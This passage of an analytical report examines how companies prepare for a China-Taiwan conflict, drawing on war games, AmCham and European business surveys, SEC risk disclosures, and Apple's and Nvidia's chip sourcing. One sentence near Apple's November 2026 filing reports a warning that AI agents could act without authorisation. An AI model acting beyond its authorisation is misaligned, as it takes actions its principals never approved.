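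The CSIS sessions included hedge funds, venture capital and private equity investors, pension funds, investment banks and multinational companies from various industries. The organisers described shocks ranging from an accidental collision to a full invasion and asked participants how they would respond. They did not model the economy or ask participants to try to win a war.

Large Chinese drills worried the participants less than might be expected, provided they looked temporary, because firms had already allowed for them. Novel events were more dangerous, even when they were small. CSIS expects that if a Chinese and a Taiwanese fighter jet collided, fast-moving hedge funds would start selling within hours, before anyone knew whether the crisis would grow. An investor who thought the two sides would calm down might sell anyway, because selling too late could cost more than selling unnecessarily.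 Serious damage to factories and supply chains would come later, and would probably require a blockade, fighting between US and Chinese forces, or something similar.

If a technology firm's plan takes effect only when parts stop arriving, it could start days or weeks after share prices begin to fall, lenders become nervous and competitors buy up spare stock. A fall in the markets is too weak a signal to justify expensive steps, but it could prompt the firm to check its cash and ask suppliers how much stock they have.

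CSIS also repeatedly found what it calls an "understanding gap" between government and business, with each guessing what the other would do. The RAND teams had a similar problem. A company cannot easily fix this alone, because its best response to a quarantine depends on sanctions that officials may not yet have chosen. The CSIS account summarizes general patterns without saying how many participants took each view, and it is probably more informative about markets than about factories because of the mix of players.

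Executives also took part in a game in New York in September 2023. According to *Silverado Conducts Tabletop Exercise on Potential China-Taiwan Conflict* (2023), Silverado Policy Accelerator ran it for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and private-sector leaders, to look for ways of calming an armed conflict. Chin's *US committee to hold war game for businesspeople* (2023) reports that the game was also meant to show financial and business executives the risks of investing in China. Politicians have good reason to invite executives they want to persuade, but the executives' attendance is evidence of little more than awareness.

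In 2026, think tanks and a Taiwanese university ran a public game set in 2030, with a round on semiconductors and AI and former industry representatives among the players. Kharis Templeman, a Stanford scholar, told Domino Theory that public exercises have "performative" limits compared with closed military ones. Public exercises with companies probably have the same limits, because a manager is unlikely to admit in front of competitors that the firm has three weeks of stock.

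### Getting staff out of Taiwan

The August 2022 drills also led firms to make plans for their staff. Seven Fortune 500 companies asked the security firm Global Guardian to define "triggers" for removing staff and assets from Taiwan, according to its chief executive, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China’s military drills around Taiwan drive foreign firms to draw up exit plans*. Global Guardian did not name the companies and had an interest in publicising demand for its services. Rupert Hammond-Chambers, president of the US-Taiwan Business Council, confirmed that companies were writing scenarios for staff, but said no council members were actively considering leaving.

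John Eastwood, a lawyer in Taipei, expected foreign staff to have plenty of time to take their families home on commercial flights, because satellites would probably detect preparations for an invasion well in advance. That is plausible for an invasion, but less so for a quarantine, which could begin with 48 hours' notice, or for a blockade that grows out of a drill. If a firm has told its staff to wait for an invasion fleet, flights might stop before the fleet leaves port.

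Governments would be trying to move far more people than companies would. In April 2025, about 40 participants and observers met at a Singapore hotel for a war game on how Southeast Asian countries could evacuate as many as 1 million of their nationals from a blockaded Taiwan, the Taipei Times reported. Some players tried to negotiate special air and sea corridors with those playing the United States, China and Japan. A company that wanted to charter an aircraft for its employees would have to wait for the same corridors.

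Engineers are harder to plan for than visiting managers, because most are Taiwanese and the plants can't run without them. In October 2022 Taiwan's intelligence chief denied a Bloomberg report of plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers if China invaded, according to Taiwan News. Bloomberg had cited an unnamed US official on a White House contingency plan, so the Taiwanese denial doesn't settle what Washington had considered. Chip buyers would still be unwise to count on TSMC's staff being moved to a plant in Arizona.

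Companies may not even want their workers to leave Taiwan. In RAND's peaceful scenario, where skilled workers were fleeing Chinese rule, the industry team preferred a stable workforce in Taiwan and had no interest in making it easier for them to move to the United States. Keeping production going can conflict with employees' interest in getting out, and companies should decide in advance which comes first.

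These reports of corporate evacuation planning date from 2022, and little seems to have been published since about what any named technology firm would do with its staff. The question remains relevant, as the Georgetown research centre CSET shows in *Big Tech in Taiwan*, a study of 17 US technology companies with links to the island. Firms have a reasonable motive for keeping their plans private, since publishing what would trigger an evacuation could panic employees or show China how to panic them.

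### What advisers tell boards

Consultants and lawyers now encourage company directors to ask for exercises. George suggests directors first ask whether managers have considered a Taiwan conflict and written a playbook for it, then work through the rest of the article's checklist in an exercise. Directors should also ask what the company learned from Russia's war in Ukraine, when slow decisions damaged some firms' reputations. Gott complained in Fortune (2023) that boards still showed "a little bit too much talk and too little action" on political risk.

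Sir Richard Shirreff, a former senior NATO general who co-founded the advisory firm Strategia Worldwide, wants companies to hold war games regularly, so that responding to a crisis becomes a habit. In Captive International's *This time, it's war* (2026), he says the risk managers who should welcome these games are the most resistant to being challenged. All three advisers work for firms that sell help with such risks. But Shirreff's complaint is believable, because a risk manager who wrote the continuity plan has little to gain from a game that shows the board its flaws.

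Exercises also vary widely in difficulty. AsiaOne's *Inside Taiwan's nightmare scenario* (2026) describes a mid-2026 exercise in which Taiwan put more than 370 government and military officials through a simulated blockade combined with an earthquake, sabotage, a bank run and finally an invasion. A company needn't rehearse all of that, but a game in which only the chip supply is cut off, while staff in Taipei still have electricity, telephones and working bank cards, wouldn't test its plan hard enough.

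### Chip designers, cloud providers and AI labs

As of late 2026, no chip designer, cloud provider or AI lab appears to have been publicly named as holding its own Taiwan exercise, although a brief mention in a trade publication would be easy to miss. The closest thing to one is a 2024 discussion of the cyberattacks that might accompany a conflict over Taiwan, in which Michael Groen, a retired US general, asked managers from Google and Microsoft whether industry and government had any kind of rehearsal.

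Jeanette Manfra, director of risk and compliance at Google Cloud, replied that Google planned internally for different scenarios and that other companies presumably did too, according to the transcript in The Cipher Brief. Manfra thought many matters involving China and Taiwan "probably need to be exercised some more", and wanted companies to practise with each other and with the government. Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, said the company constantly modelled threats, from basic scenarios to very wild ones.

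Both companies therefore have people whose job includes imagining crises, and some of them have probably considered Taiwan. But a team that models cyberattacks may not have asked how long the company could run its data centres without new processors. Neither manager described an exercise on that question, and neither represented the people who buy the chips.

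## The AmCham Taiwan surveys and other polls of firms

Surveys reach hundreds of companies at a time, compared with the few covered by war games and interviews. News reports on corporate preparation often rely on the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan's (AmCham Taiwan) annual Business Climate Survey. Each of its last four editions includes a figure on members' business continuity plans.

### The 2026 survey

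AmCham Taiwan polled its members between 18 November and 21 December 2025, and 206 of the 411 eligible companies replied. According to its *2026 Business Climate Survey* (2026), 46% of respondents were revising business continuity plans, 36% readjusting supply chains, and 27% taking no action to make their business in Taiwan more resilient. The shares add up to more than 100% because some firms were both revising plans and readjusting supply chains.

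Respondents ranked national security as the greatest risk to their operations, just ahead of cross-strait relations. But only 7% reported significant disruption from tensions in 2025, while 10% reported moderate disruption, 48% minor disruption and 35% none. Most respondents (92%) planned to maintain or increase their investment in Taiwan in 2026.

Anita Chen, the chamber's chair, wrote in the report that members had "inoculated their operations with solid continuity plans". The published results don't justify "solid", because they show how many firms were revising plans, not how good the plans were. The chamber's press release, *Taiwan Has Moved "From Flashpoint to Frontier"* (2026), also changed "revising" to "strengthening". The chamber praised its members' plans before finishing its own guidance on what a plan should cover. Chen told the broadcaster TaiwanPlus (2026) that a chamber task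 force, started late in 2025, was still working out best practice in resilience planning.

The low disruption figure doesn't show that the plans worked, either, because a firm can get through a year without a blockade even with a bad plan or none. The poll also closed eight days before the Chinese drills of 29 December 2025 and about half a year before the coast guard patrols east of Taiwan began.

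The chamber has an interest in presenting Taiwan as a good place to invest. Chen (2026), in *2026 Hsieh Nien Fan Remarks*, rejected the description of the island as a flashpoint and called it a "Global Trust Hub". This is a reason to read the percentages separately from the chamber's commentary on them, but not to doubt the percentages themselves, since the chamber did publish that over a quarter of respondents were doing nothing.

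### Four years of answers

Free Malaysia Today's *More firms prepare emergency plans in Taiwan as security concerns rise* (2026) compared the 46% with 40% a year earlier, and so did the Taipei Times. The rise looks less impressive over a longer period. The chamber's releases on the *AmCham 2023 Business Climate Survey* (2023), the *AmCham 2024 Business Climate Survey* (2024) and the *AmCham 2025 Business Climate Survey* (2025) supply the earlier figures:

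| Edition | Polled | Replies | Share | What the chamber said these firms were doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nov–Dec 2022 | 214 of 437 | 47% | "have either revised or plan to revise" plans to address the new geopolitical climate |
| 2024 | Nov–Dec 2023 | 223 of 444 | 35% | "are revising" plans to address the geopolitical climate |
| 2025 | Nov–Dec 2024 | 212 of 423 | 40% | "are revising" plans to address the current geopolitical climate |
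| 2026 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 206 of 411 | 46% | "are revising" plans to bolster resilience |

The 2026 figure is no higher than the 2023 figure, but the question seems to have changed, or at least the chamber's description of the answers did. The 47% in 2023 included firms that had already finished revising their plans and firms that only intended to start, while later editions counted firms that were revising at the time. The fall to 35% may therefore come partly from the wording, and partly from firms that rewrote their plans after the August 2022 drills and had nothing left to revise a year later.

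The last three editions are easier to compare. The rise from 35% to 46% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 40% to 46% that made headlines amounts to about ten firms and could easily have come from a slightly different set of companies replying.

The stated purpose changed as well. Until 2025 the chamber described firms as responding to geopolitics, but the later wording, "bolster resilience", could also cover preparations for typhoons, cyberattacks or tariffs. The slides for the chamber's press conference, *Business Climate Survey* (2026), put the 46% under the heading of cross-strait relations, so the chamber evidently still had China in mind, though respondents may have answered more broadly.

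The yearly figures also don't show how many firms have revised a plan at least once since 2022. The same two-fifths of members may say yes every year because they review their plans each autumn, or different firms may say yes each time, in which case most members have revised a plan by now.

Firms kept revising their plans even as they reported less disruption. Just after the August 2022 drills, AmCham Taiwan polled 529 company representatives and received 126 replies, 17% of which reported disruption. Nearly half of that small group traced the disruption to new policies or other signs of concern at their headquarters abroad, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Border Restrictions Remain Biggest Concern* (2022). One firm described a temporary ban on travel to Taiwan. By the end of 2022 about a third of respondents reported significant disruption, but the share was only 7% for 2024, according to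 AmCham Taiwan's *2025 Report* (2025), and 7% again for 2025. Local managers may be revising plans because head office asks them to, even when there has been little disruption in Taipei.

### Supply chains and tariffs

Readjusting a supply chain tends to cost more than revising a document, since it usually means new contracts or new suppliers. In early 2023, 28% of respondents said they were working on this and 18% said they were expanding to more locations outside Taiwan, according to CNN's *More US firms in Taiwan say they're seeing 'significant disruption'* (2023). A year later the shares were 23% and 16%, according to Wu's *Survey snapshot* on the technology news site Digitimes. The 36% in the 2026 edition is well above both earlier figures for readjusting supply chains.

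However, new US tariffs in 2025 gave companies another reason to change suppliers. A quarter of the members indirectly affected by the tariffs said they were reconfiguring supply chains in response, as did 38% of the much smaller group that exported tariffed goods. The chamber's results don't separate these firms from any that were preparing for a blockade.

Some of the changes increase a firm's dependence on Taiwan. In the 2026 survey, 28% of respondents had moved business out of China in the previous five years, and 56% of those, or about 32 firms, had moved at least some of it to Taiwan. A company that moves production from Shenzhen to Taoyuan has protected itself against American tariffs on China, but it would lose more in a blockade of Taiwan.

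The survey report contains one concrete account of diversification, in a message from UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. UMC has plants in Singapore, China and Japan as well as Taiwan, and is developing a 12-nanometre process with Intel for production in Arizona by 2027. It still calls Taiwan its core hub for advanced manufacturing. A 12-nanometre line would help buyers of older types of chip, but it couldn't make the processors for AI data centres.

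### What 46% can mean

About 95 of the 206 respondents said they were revising a plan. The other 205 eligible companies did not reply, so the share among all 411 could be anywhere from 23% (95 companies), if none of the 205 was revising a plan, to 73% (300 companies), if all of them were.

Neither extreme is likely. The chamber also asked about salaries, childcare, banking and regulation, so few companies can have decided whether to reply because of one question on continuity plans. A survey about risk alone might have drawn more replies from firms that worry about Taiwan. The share among all eligible members may well be fairly close to 46%. A response rate of 50% is also good for a business survey.

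The range of 23% to 73% covers only the uncertainty about members that didn't reply. A larger problem is that the chamber's members are a poor sample of the companies that buy Taiwan's chips. Many members buy no chips, and a cloud provider in Seattle or a carmaker in Stuttgart can depend on TSMC without having an office in Taiwan.

### Who answers, and for which office

Most respondents are small operations. In the 2026 survey, 64% had 200 employees or fewer, 17% had 201 to 500, 11% had 501 to 2,000 and 8% had more. The most common main activities in Taiwan were sales and distribution (39%) and services (37%). Of the companies, 55% had their headquarters in the United States and 21% were Taiwanese.

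A small office can belong to a very large company, but its managers probably answer only about the operations they run. The sales office of an American chip designer might revise its plan so that 60 employees can work from home during an air-raid alert. Its managers could then truthfully answer yes to the chamber's question even if the buyers in California, who order the processors, had done nothing. The survey could also miss a plan that does exist, because head office may have prepared for a blockade without showing the plan to the Taipei office.

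About 30% of the foreign companies said their Taiwan office reported directly to China, Hong Kong or Macau. This is a normal way to organise a region in peacetime, but in a blockade the Taipei manager would be waiting for instructions from an office under Chinese jurisdiction, whose staff might not be free to discuss the matter. A serious revision of the plan would give that manager a contact outside Chinese jurisdiction.

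The chamber's results for information and communications technology, the sector closest to cloud providers and AI labs, mostly cover growth. In 2025, 91% of these firms had stable or higher revenue, and the same share were confident of growth in 2026. All planned to maintain or increase their investment in Taiwan, and 70% planned to increase it, compared with 68% in financial services and 67% in defence.

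The chamber doesn't say how many of its technology members were revising continuity plans. Any such figure would be unreliable, because technology firms made up 10% of respondents in the 2024 edition, or about 22 companies, so one company changing its answer would move the result by more than four percentage points. The survey does show that these firms expected to have more at stake on the island.

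### Why revising a plan is weak evidence

The question covers whether a firm is working on its plan, not how prepared it is. A firm that finished a thorough plan in 2024, rehearsed it and found no reason to change it would answer no in 2025, while a firm that was only correcting the phone numbers in its plan would answer yes.

Press accounts have sometimes made the answers sound more specific than they were. Jennings, in a South China Morning Post story on the 2023 survey, wrote that nearly half of American companies in Taiwan were revising contingency plans in case of a conflict with mainland China. The chamber had said, more vaguely, that the plans addressed "the new geopolitical climate". Analysts told the newspaper that revisions could include moving assets and finding new supply chains, but the survey did not establish how many of the firms were taking such expensive steps.

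Many revisions probably deal with keeping a local office running. The German Institute Taipei, which represents Germany in Taiwan, advises companies to store food and water for staff and to make sure they can pay salaries and buy air tickets if electronic payments fail. These steps would help the office but would not replace the processors that the parent company buys from TSMC.

A yes to the chamber's question is closest to the third grade of evidence, a written plan, but the 2026 wording doesn't guarantee that the plan covers a Taiwan contingency. It would be more useful to ask firms how many weeks they could operate without parts from Taiwan, when staff last rehearsed the plan and how much money they had spent on it. Firms might refuse to answer, but the number of refusals would be informative too.

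### Polls of European companies

Two findings about European firms, published within about a week of each other in September 2026, seem to contradict each other. The European Investment Bank and the European Commission found that 64% of EU firms considered themselves ready to handle geopolitical risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU report reveals sharp divide in business preparedness for geopolitical risks* (2026). The share was 73% among large firms and below half among small and medium-sized ones. Another study found European companies inadequately prepared for an escalation between China and Taiwan, according to a Politico report relayed by the German news site FinanzNachrichten in *Studie* (2026).

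Both findings could be right. "Geopolitical risks" include tariffs, customs rules and sanctions, which European exporters have handled for years, and a firm can handle all of these well and still have no second supplier for a chip. The firms in the first study also rated themselves. The second finding is much more relevant to a Taiwan crisis, but it reached FinanzNachrichten's readers third-hand, so it deserves less weight than a survey with a published questionnaire.

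Skipped questions are another difficulty, as in BSt Europe's *European Business Survey* (2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, BSt Europe, which belongs to the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, surveyed 228 companies operating in Europe about geopolitical risks and what they expected from EU policymakers. Only about 130 to 150 answered most of the questions. If the companies that skip questions on risk are the ones that haven't thought about it, the remaining answers will make business look better prepared than it is. BSt Europe calls the survey a pilot and notes that it came before the conflict over Iran, which may have changed companies' views.

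German firms in Taiwan gave more detailed answers about the strait. The German Trade Office Taipei contacted 260 eligible respondents for its *Business Confidence Survey 2025/2026* (2026) between 25 November 2025 and 15 January 2026, and 28%, or about 73, replied. Of these, 58.3% named cross-strait relations among their most pressing challenges; only global economic growth was named more often. Yet only 23.9% said that tensions had harmed their supply chains in 2025, down from 29.1% the year before, and 26.8% expected effects on their operations over the following 12 months, down from 40.2% two years earlier.

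These results resemble the American chamber's. In both surveys, firms rank the danger near the top of their lists, feel few effects from it and intend to stay. Among the German firms, 94.4% had no plans to relocate their investments. They may still have prepared, since a company can keep its Taiwanese business and add a supplier elsewhere. The German survey drew only about 73 replies, so small changes from year to year mean little, though the fall from 40.2% to 26.8% followed a steady trend.

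Answers about energy suggest that many managers had ordinary business conditions in mind. The share of German firms concerned about Taiwan's future energy supply fell from 57.9% to 24.6% in one year. In the American chamber's survey, the share of firms concerned fell from 82% to 67%. Managers may have had good reasons to worry less about everyday power cuts, but those thinking of a blockade would have had little reason to, because Taiwan still depended on imported fuel.

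The German office asked firms what they had done in response to tariffs and let them choose several countermeasures from a list. It found that 30.9% had shifted their market focus or export destinations, 27.3% had adjusted sourcing or suppliers, 10.9% had increased local production and 29.1% had taken no specific measures. Answers to a similar question about a blockade of Taiwan, with options such as extra stock abroad or a tested second supplier, would be far more informative than the share of firms revising a document.

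The French chamber of commerce in Taiwan (CCIFT) invited its members to take part in the first confidence survey of all European companies doing business there (*2026 European Business in Taiwan*, 2026). The EU-funded survey covered geopolitical risks and supply chain resilience and stayed open until 30 June 2026. Its results do not appear to have been published by early December.

### Taiwanese firms and a consultancy's poll of chief executives

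Taiwanese companies have more to lose than foreign ones, and researchers at CSIS in Washington have surveyed them twice on whether they have moved operations out of Taiwan. *It's Moving Time* reports the July 2022 survey of over 500 executives. For *Diversifying, Not Decoupling*, Kennedy and Palazzi (2024) surveyed over 600 companies. The share of companies that had moved some operations rose from 13.0% to 17.9% between the two surveys.

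This is stronger evidence than any figure on continuity plans, because moving operations costs money and the firms were describing something they had already done. The increase is probably too large to be due to chance with samples of this size. But companies also move for cheaper labour, to avoid tariffs or to be near their customers, and "some operations" could mean either a warehouse or a factory. More than four-fifths of the firms had not moved anything out.

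The accounting and consulting firm PwC (2024) asked chief executives how exposed their companies were to various threats. In Taiwan, 38% said they were highly or extremely exposed to geopolitical conflict, compared with 18% across Asia Pacific. PwC sells advice on managing such risks, so it has a commercial interest in finding that executives are worried.

The comparison is also less striking because Taiwan's chief executives reported higher exposure to nearly every risk in PwC's survey. The figures were 54% against 20% for inflation and 33% against 11% for climate change, and the relative gap for geopolitical conflict was smaller than either. Executives in Taiwan may have been more pessimistic in general that year, or more willing to choose the top of the scale. PwC's figure measures how exposed they felt, so it is evidence of awareness but little evidence of whether they had a plan.

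## Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm: what they disclose and what they have bought

The surveyed companies were anonymous, and nobody could check their answers. Large chip buyers' annual reports deserve more trust because a company that misleads investors in one can face a lawsuit or a fine, but the risk factors sections of these reports leave out most of what a contingency plan would contain. The chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm all attended the CIA director's classified briefing on Taiwan in July 2023. All four companies have since promised to make or buy more chips in the United States, and Nvidia has also bought a stake in Intel. However, President Trump's threatened tariffs on chips could explain many of the purchases.

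### What the SEC requires

Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K governs the risk factors that companies disclose. Companies must discuss the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky", as the National Law Review quoted the rule after the SEC amended it in 2020. The SEC wanted them to concentrate on risks that reasonable investors would think important, and to replace generic warnings with ones specific to their own circumstances. They must also explain concisely how each risk affects them, according to the text of the rule on FindLaw. If the discussion runs to more than 15 pages, they must summarise the main risks in no more than two.

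Neither part of the disclosure rule requires a company to say what it has done about a risk. A chip designer has to warn investors if losing its foundry would do material harm, but it does not have to disclose how many weeks of inventory it holds or who would get the last chips.

JD Supra's legal guidance, *Drafting Risk Factors in a New AI Era*, advises companies not to add "but we're fine" disclaimers to their risk warnings, because these can weaken the legal protection the warnings provide. It also cautions that SEC staff may question vague risk descriptions that don't explain the consequences for the specific company. The advice on disclaimers is not an SEC rule, but if companies follow it, a firm with an excellent Taiwan plan could publish almost the same warning as a firm with none.

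White & Case's *Key Considerations for Updating 2024 Annual Report Risk Factors* describes four SEC enforcement actions over cybersecurity disclosures. In one, the SEC objected that companies had presented a risk as hypothetical when they knew it had already happened. If the same reasoning applies to supply chains, a chip company whose shipments were already stuck in a Chinese quarantine could not safely warn only that tensions "may" disrupt supply.

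A federal appeals court has been more lenient than the SEC. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Risk factor disclosures should not create more risk for companies*, the court called risk factor disclosures "inherently prospective in nature" and said they were not meant to tell investors about current harm. The SEC and the court disagree about harm that has already begun, but both treat a risk factor as a warning, so investors who want to know how well a company has prepared have to look elsewhere in its filings for clues.

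### How Nvidia and Apple describe the risk

Nvidia and Apple both depend on TSMC, but Nvidia tells investors more about its suppliers. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), which contains the 10-K for the year to January 2026, names TSMC and Samsung as foundries. It also names three memory suppliers and several of the contractors that assemble and test its products. Nvidia doesn't disclose what share of its chips each foundry makes, so investors can't tell from this list whether Samsung could take over much of TSMC's work or makes only a few of Nvidia's chips.

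Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025) names no foundry in its passages on suppliers. Apple writes that partners in mainland China, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam do most of its manufacturing, along with some in the United States. Nothing in these passages indicates that Taiwan matters more to Apple than Vietnam does.

| | *2026 Annual Report* (Nvidia) | Apple, fiscal 2025 10-K |
|---|---|---|
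| How Taiwan appears | In a list of places with geopolitical tensions | In lists of supplier locations and of places facing US tariffs |
| What might happen | Changing regulations and "other disruptions" | "significant disruptions" if tensions or conflict escalate |
| Other locations | Expanding into the US and Latin America | Some partners and facilities in the US |
| Second suppliers | A new foundry would bring extra expense or delays | Many components come from a single source |
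| Orders | Long-term supply agreements, deposits and prepayments | Purchase obligations, typically for up to 150 days |
| Insurance | Some policies have large deductibles and broad exclusions | May not cover all losses |

Nvidia discusses Taiwan in a risk factor about business disruptions, in a sentence that also names China, Hong Kong, Israel and Korea. The risk factor lists acts of war alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but it doesn't describe a blockade or estimate how long Nvidia could keep delivering. The summary of main risks that opens the section includes dependence on outside suppliers but not Taiwan, so investors would have to read closely to learn that Taiwan was a particular concern.

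The same risk factor is much more specific about Israel. Nvidia writes that it has about 6,000 employees in the region, that some have been on military duty for extended periods, and that this caused limited disruption to product development. These facts are easier to report than the effects of a conflict over Taiwan that may never happen. Still, Nvidia could have told investors roughly how much of its production takes place in Taiwan without predicting a war.

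Parts of the text may also be out of date. In its February 2026 10-K, Nvidia wrote that companies outside the United States manufactured, assembled, tested and packaged its wafers. But TSMC's Phoenix plant had made the first American wafers for Nvidia's AI chips by October 2025, and Nvidia writes elsewhere in the same 10-K that it is increasing its US manufacturing. Either the American share was still too small to mention or Nvidia had not updated the sentence.

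Apple and Nvidia both mention business continuity planning and warn that it "may not be sufficient for all eventualities". The shared wording is probably a stock legal phrase. Apple uses it about failures of computer systems, and Nvidia uses it after a list of disasters and wars. The warning is reasonable evidence that each company has some kind of continuity plan, since referring to plans that didn't exist would be risky, but it doesn't show that either has a plan for Taiwan.

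Apple also tells investors that it supports employees with crisis management training and has specific programmes for people in potentially high-hazard places. These measures could help staff in Taipei in an emergency, but Apple does not say which places the programmes cover.

Apple filed its next 10-K on 3 November 2026 and may have changed its wording on Taiwan. *苹果发出警告* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 每经网, is mainly about another change, a much longer warning that AI agents could act without authorisation. Apple also warned in the filing that a shortage of memory chips might get worse. Because that shortage has already begun, it can matter more to this year's sales than a blockade that may never happen, and companies have to explain it to investors sooner.

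### Stock and purchase commitments

The financial parts of the filings are more informative than the warnings. Apple's purchase obligations typically cover its forecast needs for up to 150 days. These are commitments to buy, unlike the several months of chips that McKinsey found large US companies holding in 2022. If TSMC's Taiwanese plants stopped shipping, Apple's orders for chips from those plants would go unfilled.

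Nvidia has made much larger commitments. Nvidia (2026) reported in its quarterly filing that its supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to 26 July. Its cost of revenue, which includes chips, packaging, assembly and memory, was $24.1 billion in the same period. At that rate, the commitments would pay for nearly three years of production.

Nvidia says it made these commitments to meet future demand, at a time when sales had doubled in a year and some supplies were short. It does not say in that explanation how much of the $279 billion will go to suppliers in Taiwan. A reservation at a Taiwanese plant gives Nvidia an advantage over other customers while the plant is running, but in a blockade they would all be waiting for the same ships and aircraft. Any deposits Nvidia had paid to Taiwanese suppliers would also be at risk.

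Stock outside Taiwan would be more useful. Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory in July 2026, up from $21.4 billion in January. The July figure equals about 119 days of production costs at that quarter's pace. But Nvidia probably could not keep selling for 119 days during a blockade of Taiwan, because inventories normally include unfinished parts as well as products ready to ship. Memory chips in California, for example, would not help if the processors they go with were still in Taiwan.

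Nvidia also warns in its *2026 Annual Report* that its finished goods inventory is in Asia and vulnerable to disasters and other disruptions there. It does not say how much of this inventory is in Taiwan, where it would be stuck in a crisis, rather than somewhere like Singapore, where it might be safe.

The rise in inventory may be due to a product launch rather than geopolitics. Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin, its next generation of data centre systems, in the quarter that started at the end of July. Manufacturers usually build up parts before a launch, so some of the extra $10 billion was probably for the new systems. If Nvidia were keeping a reserve for a Taiwan contingency, its inventory would stay high after the launch, and more of it would be held outside Asia.

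Neither company's insurance is likely to replace much lost business. Nvidia says some of its policies have broad exclusions but doesn't list them, and property insurance commonly excludes war. A payout also couldn't buy replacement chips if no other foundry could make the design.

### How TSMC's Arizona plants won more orders

The orders from Arizona grew out of negotiations with the new Trump administration in early 2025. Mickle reports that Howard Lutnick, Trump's pick for commerce secretary, met TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, that January and told him that TSMC could either invest in Intel and run its factories or build more of its own plants in the United States.

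Around the same time, Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang in the Oval Office that he planned tariffs on chips because making them in Taiwan was risky, according to two people familiar with the meeting. He urged Huang to make chips in the United States. Wei and Huang then discussed their problems. Wei thought Intel's factories would be a burden, and Huang thought tariffs would hurt profits. They agreed that Nvidia would buy more chips from Arizona, which would let TSMC build more plants there. Within weeks, Wei promised Lutnick another $100 billion of investment and four additional factories by 2028, two years ahead of TSMC's earlier schedule.

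That summer, Apple's Tim Cook pledged another $100 billion of investment in the United States, some of it to support TSMC and other chip manufacturers, and AMD's Lisa Su and Qualcomm's Cristiano Amon said they would make more chips there. Mickle gives no quantities for AMD or Qualcomm. Apple's $100 billion covers all kinds of investment, so the chip orders included in it could be worth much less.

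In September 2025 Lutnick went further at a Semiconductor Industry Association meeting in Washington. Four attendees told Mickle that he said the administration wanted chip executives to buy half their semiconductors from American plants, and that companies that didn't would pay a 100% tariff. A later deal with Lutnick spared Taiwanese chip companies some tariffs if they planned to produce chips in America. TSMC also promised to buy enough land in Phoenix for at least five more plants, which would roughly double the size of its complex.

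### Intel as a possible second foundry

In August 2025 Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. A few days later he met Tan and suggested that Intel give the United States 10% of the company. Tan agreed, and Intel exchanged the shares for $8.9 billion it had been due to receive under the CHIPS Act. Nvidia then invested $5 billion in Intel, and the two companies agreed to work together on AI chips.

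Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Intel equaled about 17 days of profit at its mid-2025 rate. The money bought shares rather than production, and Mickle mentions no order for Intel to manufacture Nvidia's processors. Nvidia's 10-K, filed after it announced the investment, gives TSMC and Samsung as examples of its foundries and lists Intel among its competitors.

The investment could still protect Nvidia indirectly. If it helps Intel keep making leading-edge chips, Nvidia may one day have an American alternative to TSMC. That would take years, because Nvidia would have to adapt a design to Intel's process and test it before Intel could produce it in volume. The $5 billion stake may also be an ordinary commercial investment. Nvidia invests in many companies for commercial reasons, and by July 2026 it reported equity investments of $99 billion.

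Apple's talks with Intel look more like preparation for a second supplier. Apple engineers began holding all-day meetings with Intel to evaluate Intel's manufacturing, three people familiar with the discussions told Mickle. The meetings cost little compared with an order, but a company has to do this kind of work before it can place one. Apple warns investors that changes to its supply chain take considerable time and resources. If its engineers already know which designs Intel could make, Apple would enter a crisis with months of that work done.

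As of February 2026, Mickle had reported meetings between Apple and Intel but no order. Apple may have been considering Intel only for simpler chips, or using the talks to get a better price from TSMC. It also had a political reason to be seen talking to Intel, since the US government, which was threatening Apple with tariffs, now owned a tenth of Intel.

### How much supply the American orders cover

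None of this reporting gives the share of any firm's chips that comes from the United States, and Apple's and Nvidia's filings don't give it either. TSMC's progress in Phoenix gives a rough idea of how limited the US supply is. In June 2026 one plant was operating and a second was due to start that year, according to *Trump's kowtow to China on Taiwan risks tech disaster for the U.S.*, an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Apple, Nvidia, AMD and others were sharing the first plant's output. The factories that Wei promised for 2028 will not help in a crisis before then.

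The Phoenix plants also need people from Taiwan. According to the column, around 2,000 Taiwanese engineers and other staff work there, and there are seven direct flights a week from Taipei. If a blockade began, those already in Arizona could keep working, at least for a while. But TSMC could not easily send specialists to fix a problem or start up a new plant, and some staff would probably be desperate to get home to their families.

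Forecasts for American chipmaking as a whole are also modest. SEMI, the chip industry association, expects $200 billion of spending on American plants through 2030 to increase the country's capacity by 50%. Mickle notes that the United States would still make only about 10% of the world's chips in 2030, much the same as in 2020, because other countries are building plants too. These figures cover all chips, so they can't show how many of Nvidia's processors will come from Arizona. But they suggest that Lutnick's demand for half of all chips was far beyond what American plants could supply in the next few years.

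Lutnick wants 40% of Taiwan's semiconductor manufacturing to move to the United States. If that happened, a firm that bought 40% of its chips from the US plants and 60% from Taiwan would still lose 60% of its supply in a blockade. The firm could manage that severe shortage by rationing, whereas if it lost all its supply, it would have nothing to ration once its stock ran out.

### Why American AI chips still went to Taiwan

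Nvidia's first American-made AI chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so the Arizona orders would be much less useful in a blockade than they appear.

During a blockade of Taiwan, a chip designer could finish only as many chips as its scarcest part or production step outside Taiwan allowed. Suppose a designer gets 30% of its processors from Arizona and the rest from Taiwan, and has all of them packaged in Taiwan. A blockade would cut its supply of finished chips to zero, because the Arizona processors could not be packaged. If it had arranged packaging elsewhere for 10% of its output, it could finish 10%. To use its whole Arizona order, it would need packaging outside Taiwan for all 30%, along with enough memory and other parts to match.

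The Arizona wafers would still have some value. They would be safe from an attack on TSMC's Taiwanese plants, and the designer could use them at once if another packaging plant became available. But the designer would need to have tested its chips at that plant beforehand, because a packaging company can't immediately start work on a processor it has never handled when shipping stops.

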